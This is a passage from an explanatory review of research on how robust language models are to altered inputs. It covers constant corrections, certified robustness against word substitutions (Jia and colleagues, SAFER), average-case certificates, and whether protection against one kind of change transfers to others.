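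The simpler method, which applies one constant correction, often failed to find a useful constant. On one example task, for four of the six combinations of model and kind of change, no constant improved both accuracy and stability. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and Zhou and colleagues designed it for random changes, not adversarial ones.

Most of the tests measure only the first token of an answer. In a preliminary test on longer answers, altered prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score on GSM8K by 34.3 points. Correcting the model's values at layer 8 recovered 68.8% of this loss, but correcting them at layer 32 increased the loss by 79.5%.

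### What a certificate covers

None of these methods proves that a harmful change doesn't exist. Jia and colleagues developed a method that can, for changes that replace words with similar ones. It works as follows:

1. For each word in a text, list the permitted replacements. The embeddings of the word and its replacements give a lowest and highest possible value for each number that enters the model.
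2. Calculate the lowest and highest values that each layer can produce from those ranges, through to the final score.
3. If even the worst possible score gives the correct answer, every combination of replacements does too.

For example, suppose a model averages one number per word in a two-word review and calls the review positive if the average is above zero. If the permitted replacements keep the first word's number between 0.4 and 0.9 and the second's between −0.2 and 0.3, the average must lie between 0.1 and 0.6. This proves, without testing each combination of replacements, that none can make the review negative.

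The ranges can be wider than necessary, because they include combinations of numbers that no actual word has. A failed certificate therefore doesn't prove that a harmful replacement exists. To make the ranges more useful, Jia and colleagues trained models to reduce both the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss calculated from the ranges. The table shows accuracy when a search chose the replacements.

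| Training | Film reviews, IMDB (%) | Language inference, SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 | 41 |
| Data augmentation | 35 | 71 |
| Certified | 75 | 75 |

A certificate applies to one text and one list of replacements. It doesn't cover typos, paraphrases or distractors, and it doesn't show that the replacements preserve the correct answer. Jia and colleagues based their lists on those of GeneticAttack, whose changes often failed to preserve meaning in Morris and colleagues' survey. If a permitted replacement reverses a review's meaning, a certified model is guaranteed to be over-stable on that review, because its answer can't change.

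The models in these experiments were also much simpler than BERT. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) extended certificates to BERT by running the model on many copies of the input with words randomly replaced, then combining its answers. If one answer wins by a large enough margin, no permitted replacement can change the combined answer. The method needs no access to the model's parameters, but it requires many runs for each question.

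A weaker guarantee may be enough for ordinary users. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) found that in 90.66% of the sets of word replacements it examined, a randomly chosen replacement caused an error less than a tenth of the time, although nearly all well-trained models' inputs had some harmful replacement close by. Zhou and colleagues certify this kind of average behaviour, guaranteeing that a model will answer at least 90% of a prompt's random variants correctly. After their correction, the share of prompts that qualified for Qwen3 8B under format changes rose from 9.4% to 55.7%.

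### Does protection carry over to other changes?

Protecting a model against one kind of change can leave it vulnerable to another. Belinkov and Bisk's translation system was unaffected by scrambled letters but failed on keyboard errors. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give a reason to expect protection to carry over better in newer models. None of the changes they tested lowered accuracy much more than the others, and the researchers suggest that different changes act as interchangeable noise. However, the changes were mild, and those that lead to similar average accuracy may still affect different answers.

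Recent training studies mostly measure transfer within one kind of input change. Jiang and Zhai's reinforcement learning carried over to new words for an ordering, and Zhou and colleagues fitted their correction to some prompt formats and tested it on others. Neither result shows that a model trained on reworded relations would handle typos better, or that a correction for formatting would help with distractors. A direct test would train a model on one kind of change and measure it on all the others, including edits that change the correct answer, because a model trained to keep its answers could also keep them when they should change.

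The training and correction experiments from 2026 cover only open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Researchers outside the companies can't retrain the leading commercial models in the same way, so their evidence on those models comes from comparing sizes and levels of reasoning. The newest commercial models in the size and reasoning studies discussed here are GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and their developers have since released stronger ones.
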